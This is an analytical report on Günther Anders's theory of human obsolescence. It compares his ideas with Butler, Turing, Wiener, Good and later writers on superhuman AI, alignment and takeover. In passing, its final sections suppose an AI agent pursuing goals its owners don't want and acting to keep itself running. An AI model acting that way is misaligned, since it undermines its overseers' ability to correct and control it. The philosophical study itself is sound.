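# Günther Anders on Human Obsolescence and Later Arguments about Superhuman AI

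## What did Günther Anders mean by human obsolescence?

Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German-Jewish philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, argued that human beings had fallen behind the things they make. He thought that people can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot picture what it would do, that they feel clumsy next to a good machine, and that they live inside industrial systems that need them less and less. He called this condition *Antiquiertheit*, which translators now mostly render as "obsolescence." English-speaking readers long neglected him, but that has changed over the last decade, as Dawsey notes in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (2026), partly because of worry about artificial intelligence.

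Anders was born Günther Stern, the son of the psychologist William Stern, who is best known for his work on the intelligence quotient. He studied with Martin Heidegger and Max Scheler and wrote his doctorate under Edmund Husserl. His first wife was Hannah Arendt. He fled to Paris after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 and moved to the United States three years later, where he lived partly on odd jobs on the West Coast. In 1950 he settled in Vienna. He later exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, an American airman who had taken part in the bombing of Hiroshima and regretted it.

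The first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* was published in Munich in 1956, with the subtitle "On the Soul in the Age of the Second Industrial Revolution". It contains four essays, on shame before machines, radio and television, Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, and the atomic bomb. Anders told his friend Herbert Marcuse that he had "cobbled together" the book. The second volume did not appear until 1980. In the preface to *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II*, Anders explains that while humanity faced possible physical destruction, he thought it a luxury to theorise about mere dehumanisation, so he spent the intervening years campaigning against nuclear weapons and the Vietnam War. He adds that he returned to theory because he was "too old for praxis". He planned a third volume but never published it. The University of Minnesota Press published the first full English translation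 of volume one, by Christopher John Müller, in December 2025, according to Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025).

The English title uses "obsolescence," but Pollman's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* points out that "antiquatedness" would be more literal, and that the German word is itself old-fashioned. Something antiquated is behind the times, while something obsolete, according to Political Theology's *Promethean Speculations*, has lost its purpose and its place in the world. A person can be antiquated without being obsolete. English readers thinking of automation and lost jobs will tend to notice only the second sense, but Anders meant both at different moments, among other things.

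### The Promethean gap

The central idea of the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (Anders 1956) is that human beings and the world of their products move at different speeds and fall further out of sync every day. Anders calls this growing mismatch the *prometheisches Gefälle*. *Gefälle* means a slope or drop, and English writers translate the phrase as the Promethean gap, gradient or discrepancy. Prometheus is the Titan of Greek myth who stole fire for humankind.

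Human production has no built-in limit, since people can always make something new and feel under pressure to do so. The other human faculties have limits that differ from one another. Imagination can stretch some way, feeling less far, and the body hardly at all. As production accelerates, the gap between it and these faculties grows, even if people become no stupider or more callous than their grandparents were. Anders lists four such gaps in the introduction to volume one.

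- **Making and imagining.** People can make the hydrogen bomb, but they cannot picture the consequences of what they have made.
- **Doing and feeling.** People can bomb hundreds of thousands to death, but they cannot mourn them or repent of it.
- **Knowledge and conscience.** What people know no longer produces a matching sense of responsibility.
- **Device and body.** The human body, which no one has tailored to the machine, trails behind everything else.

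An English extract from Anders's essay on the bomb, published as *Reflections on the H Bomb* in the magazine *Dissent* in 1956, gives an example of the gap between knowledge and conscience. Anders writes that a modern undertaking passes through so many specialists that each sees only his own job. Each works conscientiously, yet their combined work can kill everyone without any of them doing something that conscience would have stopped. When the planners also hand the decision to a calculating machine, no one asks whether the goal was right, because the machine only works out the best means to it.

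Anders put numbers on the gap between what people can do and what they can feel. In "Commandments in the Atomic Age", a short text he sent to Eatherly that *The Promethean Gap* quotes at length, he reckons that a person can at best repent the murder of one man and may be able to imagine ten, but can destroy a hundred thousand without difficulty. These numbers are not measurements, but they show that he thought our faculties fail in a definite order, with feeling failing before imagination. In his 1956 introduction, he gives the example of a bomber pilot whose case had been in the American press. The pilot had helped destroy cities without a second thought. After the war he tried to take in what he had done, could not, and withdrew to a monastery. A year later, newspapers quoted him as saying, "I still don't get it."

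Anders described people as "behind" their products, but he did not advise them to catch up. He denied that the pace of the products was the right one, and thought it quite possible that they required something impossible of people and were driving them into a collective illness. He wanted philosophy to map the limits of every human faculty, as Immanuel Kant had mapped the limits of reason. He also wanted people to enlarge their imagination, but so that they could answer for what they do, not to keep up with machines.

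He also took the gap to be universal. Marxists had already noticed that ideas lag behind economic conditions, and Anders treated this as one case of a wider pattern that affects every class and country. He wrote that it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. Dawsey, writing for a socialist readership, objects that this excuses capitalism, because if the problem lies in the constitution of human beings, it becomes hard to see who profits from it or who might resist. Anders's view is stronger than Dawsey's on the bomb, since fallout harms people whatever their income. His view is weaker on shame before machines, because a worker who cannot keep pace with a conveyor belt stands in a different relation to it than the belt's owner does.

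### Promethean shame

The essay on shame opens with a diary entry from 1942 about a visit Anders made with an acquaintance to an exhibition of technology in California (Pollman places the scene in a museum, Toscano on a factory tour). Whenever one of the complicated machines started up, the acquaintance "lowered his eyes and fell silent" and put his hands behind his back. He seemed to Anders to be ashamed of having brought such heavy, graceless and obsolete instruments near such precise machines.

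Anders calls this feeling Promethean shame. People feel it before machines they have made themselves, and not only because the machines do the job better. The man is ashamed, in Toscano's translation, of "having become instead of having been made". A machine is designed in every detail, whereas a person is born with a body that nobody planned in detail and that is full of compromises. Mass-produced articles also have a kind of immortality that people lack, because the model survives every copy. If one light bulb fails, an identical one takes its place. Anders calls this "industrial Platonism", after Plato's doctrine that the eternal form outranks the perishable thing.

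In Anders's account, people suffer because they are not good enough at being things, whereas critics of industry had long said that people suffer because it treats them as things. Anders drew on his own factory work in exile, describing how a worker who fails to keep time with the machine suddenly notices himself as an awkward leftover that does not fit. The wish to stop being a leftover leads to what Anders calls human engineering, the attempt to refit people to the demands of machines.

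The exhibition scene is weak evidence. It concerns one man on one morning, who said nothing, and the explanation comes entirely from the observer. Someone who falls silent and puts his hands behind his back in front of a machine may be ashamed, bored, or following the rule not to touch. Anders needed the scene to illustrate something he believed he had seen in many places, and it does, but it cannot show how common such shame is.

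### Apocalypse blindness

In his essay on the bomb, Anders asks why people who know that a nuclear war could kill everyone carry on as usual. He answers that fear, like sorrow, has a limited capacity, and a hydrogen bomb exceeds it, so that a city full of dead people "remains a mere word to us". He calls this apocalypse blindness. He describes people in this condition as "smaller than ourselves" and as inverted Fausts. Goethe's hero had boundless longings and too little power to satisfy them, whereas people now have nearly boundless power and cannot feel what it can do. The blindness also makes catastrophe easier to cause. Imagining his victim may hold back a would-be murderer, but no such restraint protects a city from the people who bomb it. As a remedy, Anders proposes training the moral imagination through repeated exercises, though he admits he does not know whether it can be stretched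 far enough.

### Three senses of obsolescence

Anders used "obsolescence" for both shame at an exhibition and numbness before the bomb, which are very different conditions, and he never sorted the word's meanings. The division into inferiority, superfluity and inadequacy is this report's own, made to compare him with later writers on AI.

*Inferiority* means that products perform better than the people who made them. The man with his hands behind his back feels this inferiority. Performance here can mean precision, speed, endurance, or how easily a broken part can be replaced with an identical one.

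*Superfluity* means that the machines run without us. The idea is most prominent in volume two, where Anders claims that technology has become the subject of history and that human beings are now only "co-historical", carried along beside it. He describes a modern economy as a chain in which machines make machines that make further machines, with people only at the two ends. They invent something at the start and consume the products at the end so that production can continue. He expected the machines to merge eventually into one "megamachine". He jokes that an honest version of the Lord's Prayer would have the products asking, "Give us this day our daily eaters." People in this picture are no longer the ones for whose sake things happen, but production still depends on their consumption, and the advertising industry exists to keep up their demand.

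*Inadequacy* means that people cannot imagine, feel or answer for what they do with their products. It includes the first three of the four gaps and apocalypse blindness.

Each of these kinds of obsolescence can occur without the others. Anders's main example of inadequacy is the hydrogen bomb, which is not better than human beings at anything they do and needs a crew and a chain of command. A machine can make people obsolete in this sense without being clever, as long as its effects are large. The exhibits of 1942 may well have outdone any human hand, but their engineers understood perfectly what they were for. The customer at the end of the production chain is superfluous as a source of purposes, even though machines are no better at consuming the products.

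Anders's emphasis shifted among inferiority, inadequacy and superfluity. In 1956 he introduced the gap between device and body with the words "finally and above all", which puts inferiority first. In his 1979 preface he described nearly all the essays in the second volume as variations on one theme, the unequal capacity of our different faculties, which is closest to inadequacy. In the introduction to that volume he described the gap in economic terms, first as the distance between what people can produce and what they can use, then as the distance between the most they can produce and the most they can need. Both versions are closer to superfluity. Toscano gives a further reason to distinguish these senses. He suggests separating shame from the gap, because tools might help people grasp what they collectively do. Film, for instance, could show workers the whole of a process of which each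 sees only a part. If so, a technology that outperforms the eye could reduce inadequacy even though it makes the eye inferior.

### Exaggeration as a method

Anders called his work "occasional philosophy", a cross between metaphysics and journalism. He began with particular experiences, such as television or the assembly line, and jumped from them to very general claims. In his 1956 introduction, he warned readers that some of his descriptions were exaggerated.

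Anders defends this by comparison with microscopes and telescopes, which reveal things invisible to the naked eye by enlarging them. Faced with such things, he says, we must either exaggerate or give up knowing. His own subject, what the age of machines does to the soul, is of this kind because of the Promethean gap. If feelings lag behind products, then the feelings that suit the new products are still half-formed, and some will never form properly and will show themselves only in breakdowns like the pilot's. Describing these feelings in sharp outline turns them into caricatures, but without that outline we could not see them at all. Anders therefore takes the direction in which people seem to be changing, extends it, and portrays the end point as if they had already reached it. He adds that an exaggerated portrait suits the age because the age exaggerates too, using extreme means to force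 people into shape.

The argument for extending the line is better than the comparison with the telescope. A telescope enlarges something that already exists, and an astronomer can check the image against another instrument, whereas an extended line adds something that doesn't exist yet. Extending the line is still a respectable method as long as the reader knows Anders is doing it. When he writes in the present tense that people are ashamed of having been born, he is claiming that such a tendency exists and that this is where it leads. Readers can test whether the tendency exists, but it shouldn't count against him that most people in 1956, or now, would deny feeling such shame.

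If we excuse Anders's statements that did not come true as exaggerations, then those that did come true were exaggerations too, and his admirers cannot count them as successful forecasts. Many people who now praise Anders for seeing AI coming ignore this.

Anders also did not always keep to his method of enlargement. In the preface to volume two, he says that his picture of humanity will hold for tomorrow and the day after tomorrow too, because the technological stage of history is "definitive and irrevocable" and nothing can follow it except, possibly, the end of the world. This is a very strong prediction, and he does not present it as an enlargement. In a footnote, he concedes that North Vietnam's victory contradicted his conviction that technocracy had already won. He then argues that the defeat left American supremacy untouched, since a technologically superior power could regard its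 own defeat with indifference, while the victors had yet to recover. This is partly fair as a remark about the late 1970s. But it is a worrying defence of the thesis, because if the thesis survives the better-armed side losing the war, it is hard to say what outcome would have counted against it.

### Superhuman AI and alignment

*Superhuman AI*, a term from the later debate that Anders did not have, means an AI system that outperforms the best people. The term can be used narrowly, for a system that does this in a single domain, such as a chess program that no grandmaster can beat, or broadly, for one that does it in nearly all intellectual work. Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describing something close to the broad kind, which he calls "powerful AI", as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant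 fields".

*Alignment* is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers, or humanity as a whole, intend. The problem arises because engineers train these systems on examples and rewards rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system can learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the intended goal during training. The essay in *Political Theology* instead describes people aligning themselves with the logic of their machines, which is closer to Anders's thinking.

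## Did Anders foresee machines that outthink people, and did AI risk writers learn from him?

In the essay on Promethean shame, Anders tells a story about General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the American and allied forces in the Korean War. MacArthur had proposed measures against China that might have set off a third world war, and his superiors would not leave that decision to him. According to Anders, they handed it to an "electric brain", a computer, instead of making it themselves, and the computer calculated that the larger war would not be worthwhile. This is the closest Anders came to describing a machine that replaces an expert's judgement, so it matters whether the story is true and what sort of machine he had in mind.

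### MacArthur and the electric brain

The first of Anders's two conclusions from the story concerns data. In *Passivität im Kostüm der Aktivität*, an article on Anders and cybernetics (the study of control through feedback), Maschewski and Nosthoff (2018) point out that he used the English verb "to feed" for what the operators did to the machine. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* explains that the computer was supposed to calculate all the data, which in practice meant all the data that could be fed to it. Deaths and ruined countries are counted only once somebody has turned them into figures. A consideration that nobody can turn into a figure, such as whether the United States had any right to run the risk, is left out before the calculation starts, even though nobody has decided that it is unimportant.

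The second conclusion is about responsibility. On Anders's reading, MacArthur's superiors preferred the machine because his brain was human, not because they found any particular fault in it. The machine advised against the war, but this did not comfort Anders, since people had still let a thing judge whether they should risk their existence. He generalised the point in the essay on the bomb, where he calls computers "oracle machines" and electronic conscience-automata, which "whirr and hum and assume responsibility" while people wash their hands of it. He also writes there that responsibility gives way to a mechanical "response", and that the machines turn what one ought to do into what is correct in the way a chess move is correct. A chess move is correct if it helps the player win, regardless of whether winning is worthwhile.

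The historical record does not support the story. President Harry Truman dismissed MacArthur on 11 April 1951 after the general had repeatedly contradicted his policy in public. Six days earlier, according to *5 Apr 1951*, an entry on the volunteer-run history site WW2DB, Congressman Joseph Martin had released a letter in which MacArthur criticised Truman's strategy of limited war. That same day the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, drafted orders that would have let MacArthur attack airfields inside China, with nuclear weapons if necessary. So they were still preparing for the kind of escalation that Anders's machine had supposedly ruled out. The orders never reached MacArthur. *Within Limits*, a history of the US Air Force in Korea, also attributes the ban on bombing China, conventional as well as nuclear, to Americans. When the Senate held hearings on the dismissal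 that spring, the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs defended it in their own names.

The American armed forces did have computers. The army's ENIAC had been calculating artillery tables since the 1940s, and the air force was using early machines to check whether industry could supply its mobilisation plans. Journalists already called such machines brains, as in Science News' January headline *Electronic “Brain” Joins U. S. Army in February* (1952). Anders may have read a newspaper report about such a calculation and made far too much of it, but that is a guess.

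The discrepancy matters because Truman and his advisers distrusted MacArthur in particular, for reasons they could name, whereas Anders needs them to have distrusted human judgement in general. His defence of exaggeration doesn't help him, because he defended exaggerating tendencies, and this is a report of an event. The essay in Political Theology retells the story as history and says that the outsourcing of war decisions began with it. It is safer to read the story as a parable. Both conclusions can still stand on that reading, since a calculation leaves out whatever nobody entered, regardless of what happened in Korea. But the story can't show that governments were already letting computers decide about war in 1951.

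### What Anders's machines can and cannot do

Anders's complaint is that people defer to oracle machines, and they can defer to a very stupid one if its output looks objective and spares them from answering for a decision. He anticipated this deference, but that does not show he foresaw machines whose judgment would justify it.

His account of human inferiority supports the same conclusion. Anders (1956), in *L'obsolescence de l'homme*, the French translation of volume one, says that nobody could list all the defects people are ashamed of, because the list would match the virtues of every real and possible instrument. He discusses the two he thinks most serious. The first is that people are badly moulded, because each machine needs an operator of a different shape and a person's shape is already fixed. The second is that people die and have no replacements.

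Anders illustrates the second defect with a visit he made about ten years earlier to a dying man in a Californian hospital. The man asked whether the doctors could preserve "us", as one preserves fruit. When Anders said no, he asked whether they had any "spare men", like spare bulbs. His last words to Anders were "Isn't it a shame?" Anders concludes that the shame was undeniable. But in ordinary English the phrase means "isn't it a pity?", and a man may well regret that he is dying and feel no shame about it. In either case, he was comparing himself with preserved fruit and light bulbs, which cannot think.

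Computers do appear in volume one, where Anders describes how people react to them. The blog Desperado Philosophy quotes his account of a man who murmurs that it is incredible what the machine can do, and whom it "half gives … the creeps and half puts … to shame". The blogger finds this one of the more perceptive descriptions of how people react to generative AI, meaning programs that produce text and images. It may be perceptive about the feeling, but it contains no claim about what the machine understands. In volume two Anders complains about the quantity of data computers produce, saying that one of them can produce more in a second than a thousand men could use. He also predicted there that computers would become smaller, quieter, more connected and almost invisible, and more powerful for that reason. He was right about the hardware and its place in daily life, but he was not predicting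 whether computers would reason better than people.

Self-improvement is a harder case, because some of Anders's language sounds close to it. In volume two he describes the machinery of a conformist society as never running quite faultlessly. It is always in danger of losing the conformity it has gained, and always in need of improvement and capable of it, so it constantly maintains and corrects itself. Maschewski and Nosthoff read this as an early account of self-learning, self-regulating systems. The passage does describe feedback, but what improves is how well a society, people included, keeps its members in line. A thermostat also corrects itself, without becoming a better thermostat. Later writers on AI worry about feedback that makes a system better at improving systems.

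Anders leaves people at the beginning of his chain of production, as inventors. He also gives his machines an urge to absorb their surroundings, which recalls instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources. But a machine can absorb its surroundings without becoming more intelligent. None of these passages describes superhuman AI in the broad sense, or a machine that designs its own successor. Still, his list of human defects is open-ended, so it could include thinking less well than a machine, which would give people another reason for shame.

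### Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good

Anders's 1956 remarks on computers came some years into a public argument about what the machines might do, and nearly a century after the first well-known statement of the idea that machines could surpass people. Newspapers in the United States, where he lived until 1950, and in Europe were already discussing the new calculators while he was there. On 28 December 1948 a Dominican friar, Dominique Dubarle, responded in *Le Monde* to *Cybernetics*, a book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, with an article about the prospect of a machine that governs. *La machine à gouverner*, a study of the episode, describes it as one of the first articles in the general press on the calculators built during the war. Time's *Come the Revolution* reported on a dinner at which Wiener warned managers that automatic factories and mechanical "brains" might arrive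 faster than society could find a place for the people they replaced.

The English writer Samuel Butler made that statement in "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler applied Charles Darwin's theory, then four years old, to engines and watches. He argued that machines vary and people keep and copy the better ones, so machines improve far faster than animals do. He noted that machinery already helped to produce machinery and that more and more people spent their lives tending it. He thought people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. Butler wrote the letter half in jest, and he expanded the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

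Unlike Anders, Butler explains why machines would keep improving even though no one plans it, and he treats intelligence as something they might acquire by small steps. His letter already contained two of Anders's more striking images, the chain of machines producing machines and the human being as their attendant. But he doesn't describe what it is like to be overtaken. His future humans are contented domestic animals, probably better fed than before. Anders adds people who compare themselves with machines, feel inferior, and may go to some lengths to become more like them. This makes the process more believable because it explains why people would cooperate.

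The British mathematician Alan Turing moved the discussion from evolution to thinking. In "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a talk he gave in Manchester around 1951 but did not publish, he described machines that would learn from experience, as children do. He thought that once machines began thinking this way, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Since they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another, he expected them to take control at some stage, and he cited *Erewhon* for the idea.

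In five or six sentences, Turing argues that machines can learn to think and that people will lose control because machines will think better than they do. Anders never made this argument in his two volumes. But Turing also came close to Anders's idea of Promethean shame. In a BBC talk of May 1951 he said that even if we kept thinking machines in their place, such as by switching off the power at the right moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this with the humiliation of being overtaken by the pig or the rat. In Manchester he joked that intellectuals need not fear unemployment, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep their intelligence up to the standard of the machines. Anders would have recognised that as human engineering. But the humiliation Turing described would come from machines surpassing human intelligence, which hasn't happened yet.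 Anders thought people were already ashamed of having been born, and that performing better would not cure this.

Wiener had already discussed responsibility passing to machines in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, published in 1950 and revised in 1954, which makes him the most difficult comparison for anyone crediting Anders with the idea. Replying to Dubarle, Wiener argued that governing machines were less dangerous in themselves than in the hands of a few people who might use them to control everyone else. He also warned that anyone who throws the problem of responsibility onto a machine will find it coming back "seated on the whirlwind". Maschewski and Nosthoff note that Anders seldom mentions cybernetics or its practitioners by name, so it is uncertain whether he took the idea from Wiener, though a German translation of Wiener's book had been available since 1952.

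In 1960 Wiener went further in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", an article in *Science*. He discussed programs that learn by playing games, including a draughts program that had come to beat the man who wrote it. Such a machine can outperform its designer and work too fast for anyone to step in. If so, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His main example was a machine trained on war games to advise on nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may recommend a policy that wins on points but destroys the country.

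Anders, in the MacArthur story, and Wiener both imagine a computer advising on a world war, and both object that it will pursue a chess player's kind of correctness. Anders goes no further than complaining that the machine can handle only what people feed it. Wiener sees, as Anders did not, that a machine that learns will find ways of satisfying its instructions that no one thought of, so a small mistake in the instructions can have a very large effect. Later writers call this problem alignment. Wiener also suggests, as something like a remedy, that people's understanding of their machines should keep pace with the machines' performance.

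Four years before Wiener, Anders had published a broader version of the worry that people will not understand the machine in time, which he called the Promethean gap. His version also covers people who understand the machine perfectly, know what it will do, and feel nothing. An engineer who specifies the purpose of a bomber's computer without error, and feels nothing about what the bomber will do, has solved Wiener's problem but still shows the gap Anders described.

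The last of the four, the British statistician I. J. Good, had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) he defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument that follows takes only a few lines:

1. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
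2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument is weak at the third step, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, and the process could then slow down. Still, Good gives premises that readers can dispute, and Anders offers no comparable argument. In Anders's chain of production people remain the inventors, whereas Good argues that machines would take over that role.

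Good in turn showed little interest in what a docile machine would do to its owners. He opened the article with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. If he was right and the machine stayed obedient, people would never need to invent anything again, and they would rely for every hard question on a device whose reasoning they could not follow. Good saw this as the happy outcome. Anders would have seen it as the oracle machine in its most complete form, and his worry would remain even though the machine's obedience had removed Good's.

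### Influence, priority and resemblance

One writer influences another when the later one takes something from the earlier, directly or through a third person. A writer can be the first to state an idea without influencing anyone, and two writers can have similar ideas without any contact. The writers just discussed are connected by influence. Turing cited Butler, and Good had been Turing's colleague. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument about superhuman AI widely known, quotes Good's passage. The computer scientist Stuart Russell builds on both Turing's and Wiener's warnings in *Human Compatible* (2019).

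It is an open question whether Anders similarly influenced Bostrom or Russell, but the circumstances make it unlikely. He cannot have influenced Butler or Turing, who wrote before *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* came out. Wiener and Good would have needed German to read it. Fuchs (2017) wrote in *Günther Anders’ Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* that Anders's main work had still not appeared in English and that he remained rather undiscovered. Müller translated the essay on shame, which includes the MacArthur story, only in 2016, two years after Bostrom's book came out.

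Some of Anders's work was available in English. His remarks on planners and calculating machines appeared in the *Dissent* extract in 1956, and his letters to Eatherly followed in the early 1960s, with a preface by Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and anti-nuclear campaigner. Someone working on AI could have come across him there, but would have known him as a moralist of the nuclear age and had to work out what his ideas had to do with machine intelligence.

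Hecker's (2018) *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, a doctoral thesis in politics at Cambridge, is the most direct attempt to connect Anders with the people who now study existential risk. It discusses their field alongside Heidegger, Arendt and Anders. Bostrom, who introduced the term existential risk in the early 2000s, uses it for dangers that could end "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently ruin its chances of developing well. Hecker found that the field included economists, physicists, lawyers and computer scientists but hardly any historians or political theorists, and argued that its members therefore believed they were almost alone in studying these dangers. He quotes Bostrom's 2009 remark that recent years had brought "three serious books and one major paper" on the subject, and a similar remark by the astronomer Martin Rees.

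Hecker disagrees, arguing that Heidegger, Arendt and Anders had already studied the same transformation with a different question in mind. Existential risk researchers ask what to do about it, while the three philosophers wanted to understand the condition in which a need for such action could arise. Hecker finds Heidegger of limited use because Heidegger saw even concern for human survival as an expression of the will to master things through technology, which leaves no reason to act. Arendt and Anders kept his criticism of technology but also cared whether the species survived. Hecker takes from them the idea of an imbalance between the human capacity to act and the capacities to understand and imagine, which Anders calls the Promethean gap.

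Hecker's strongest charge is that existential risk researchers try to save humanity by a logic that "cannot make sense of this concept". He argues that they treat the future as a problem of technological optimisation and so cannot say what is worth saving. Bostrom's definition gives this some support, since intelligent life that originated on Earth need not be human. But people can know that a nuclear war or an engineered plague would be a disaster without a settled theory of what humanity is, just as a doctor can save a patient without a theory of personhood. The charge is more serious for AI, because the AI that endangers people might itself count as intelligent life. Hecker closes with AI for related reasons. He observes that people treat it as both a threat to humanity and the solution to all of humanity's problems, and he connects this attitude with Anders. For superintelligence in particular,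 however, he sees an almost uncanny likeness to Heidegger's worry that technological understanding is thoughtless.

Hecker does not claim that AI risk writers read Anders. He chose the three philosophers as one suitable starting point among many, and if he is right that the field neglected political theory, direct influence from Anders is less likely. He offers evidence that their ideas resemble later ones and came first, though they came first only on extinction in general. In 1956, decades before Bostrom's definition, Anders argued that the power of self-destruction had changed what it is to be human. But Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had publicly warned the year before that nuclear war might end the human race.

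Anders could also have influenced AI risk writers indirectly, through Hans Jonas. According to À contretemps, Jonas studied under Heidegger at Marburg in the same years as Anders. Jonas became an important source for European thinking about precaution, and argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that the new reach of technology creates a duty to ensure that humanity continues. But any likeness between the two men's ideas could come from Heidegger, so it is little evidence that Jonas passed on Anders's ideas.

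A better candidate is the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who has written both a history of cybernetics and a theory of catastrophe that openly draws on Anders. Dupuy retells Anders's parable in which Noah puts on mourning clothes for people who have not yet died. Asked when the catastrophe happened, Noah answers that it will be tomorrow, and that he mourns today because tomorrow no one will be left to do it. That evening a carpenter and a roofer come to help him with the ark, so that his story may turn out false. Dupuy likewise thinks people act on a catastrophe only when they treat it as already fixed in the future, and he recommends treating it that way in order to prevent it.

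Anders's influence on Dupuy is well documented, but Dupuy's influence on writers who worry about superhuman AI is not established. In Hecker's introduction, Dupuy appears only in a footnote, alongside Nassim Taleb and Cass Sunstein, as a possible starting point for a different study. Bostrom and those who follow him also approach catastrophe differently from Dupuy. They ask how probable it is and how much a given effort would reduce that probability, whereas Dupuy objects that people do not believe in a disaster they consider merely probable, however high the probability.

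Anders has plainly influenced a different group, critics who were already thinking about AI when they turned to him and who apply his ideas to it. *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019) uses him to argue that reliance on AI leads to moral atrophy. The essays in *Political Theology* also apply his ideas to AI, as does a review in *Public Discourse* (2026), which observes that his question of whether humanity should go on existing has expanded with AI and transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology.

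## Do the machines in Anders have goals of their own?

Arguments about superhuman AI usually describe a system that pursues a goal and gets around people who obstruct it. Anders wrote about conveyor belts, radios, power stations and bombs, which have no goals, so a critic can object that he shares only vocabulary with the later writers. When Anders says that machines "dream", he is using a figure of speech, whereas an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks over many steps by itself, may really be working towards something its owners don't want. The objection is clearly right about a conveyor belt, but it is harder to judge for machines in Anders's sense, because he used the word for much more than devices.

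### From one machine to a single apparatus

Anders sets out his argument in "The Obsolescence of Machines", whose two parts, from 1960 and 1969, appear in volume two. He begins by rejecting the distinction between equipment and organisations. A company has to coordinate its squads of workers with one another and with its telephones and punch-card machines, so Anders considers it an apparatus in the same literal sense as a lathe. He thinks it is even the more advanced kind, since it unites more energy and effort. Lukoschik's article on machinery and human activity, *Maschinerie und die abgetötete menschliche Tätigkeit* (2003), explains that Anders has in mind a structure whose parts, whether steel or people, exist only to serve the whole, which discards them when they wear out.

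A bottling machine illustrates the next steps of the argument. It needs bottles of one exact width, a steady current, a mechanic, lorries to take the crates away and customers who empty the bottles fast enough. If any of these fails, the machine stops, however well built it is. It runs best when its surroundings, including the glassworks, the power station, the haulage firm and the shoppers, are as predictable as the machine itself, and the two then form one larger machine. That larger machine also needs things from outside, such as sand and coal, so the same reasoning applies to it. In 1969 Anders wrote this out as a series in which machine M1 absorbs its surroundings and becomes M2, M2 becomes M3, and so on, in principle without end.

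No single machine can have the whole world shaped to its needs, though, because countless others need the same world. Anders concludes that machines can fit together perfectly only if they all become parts of one apparatus. This total apparatus would have no "outside" (*Außerhalb*). Everything in it would have a function, and everyone born into it would be one of its functionaries. He admits that it doesn't exist yet, but he thinks we can understand present machines only by looking at where they are heading. He writes that for these machines, whatever they cannot seize does not exist, and the world is a zone waiting to be occupied.

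Lukoschik supports the middle step of this argument with the work of the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who held that complicated machinery made a commercial society secure its supplies of labour, land and money by turning all three into commodities. If so, the labour market grew up partly to meet the needs of the factory, even though the factory had no goal of creating one.

The last step is much weaker. Every machine needs some other machines, but it doesn't follow that they all belong to one apparatus, any more than everyone has the same mother because everyone has a mother. The bottler can buy from three glassworks that have no dealings with each other. Standard sizes and spare stock let enterprises work together while remaining separate.

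Anders came close to conceding this in 1969, when he discussed the November 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States and part of Canada. Electric trains stopped, but cars kept going because they had petrol in their tanks. He concluded that the larger a machine is, the more danger its parts are in, so a central system must leave each part an emergency reserve. He also thought planners should look for the best size, which might not be the largest. In 1960 he had written that the fight for a single machine "can no longer fail", though he already saw that one fault in such a machine could paralyse everything.

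Who made the correction matters to the objection. When the grid became fragile, engineers and regulators had to notice and add the reserves. An agent that wanted to keep running and could foresee the blackout would have had a reason to add them itself.

### The dream of the machines

The first section of the 1960 essay is called "The dream of the machines", and Anders uses similar language throughout, describing machines as burning with impatience and ashamed of any piece of the universe they have not yet occupied. The available English text was made from a Spanish translation, but Maschewski and Nosthoff quote the original German as "Traum der Maschinen" and "totale Maschine", so the dream is Anders's own word. The English does soften one phrase. Its "popular community of the machines" is *Volksgemeinschaft der Apparate* in German, and *Volksgemeinschaft* was the Nazi name for a racially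 defined national community. Anders intended the allusion. He writes that the Nazi stormtroopers who sang "and tomorrow the whole world" were repeating a refrain they had learned from machines, and he calls political totalitarianism an effect of a tendency that belongs to technology.

The translation also blurs the maxim that the total machine addresses to its parts. In English it seems to be addressed to all of them together, but in the German that Maschewski and Nosthoff quote, it is addressed to a single part: I need you entirely, but in an emergency I don't need you. This is close to Lukoschik's description of the employee, who must give the firm everything but gains no claim on it by doing so.

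Anders did not mean the machines' dreaming literally. In his first thesis of 1969 he writes that a "will to power" is innate to every machine, but says he is using Nietzsche's expression metaphorically. He adds that each machine grows beyond itself "whether it wants to or not". So the machines do not literally want to expand, since something that did could at least sometimes hold back, and Anders says that no machine can.

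Lukoschik defends Anders's wording against the complaint that it gives dead things a will. On his reading, Anders wanted to attack the comfortable belief that people are still the ones acting. Past a certain point the initiative passes to the system of machines, and people merely take part. Lukoschik compares this with Karl Marx, who wrote that money strives for independence and that capital by nature drives beyond its own limits. Marx could write this way because he thought capital was a relation between people that only looks like a thing. Investors who stop investing lose out to those who continue, and "capital strives to grow" is a short way of describing what they all do. If we read Anders similarly, the dream of the machines is shorthand for the behaviour of people whose living depends on keeping the machines running.

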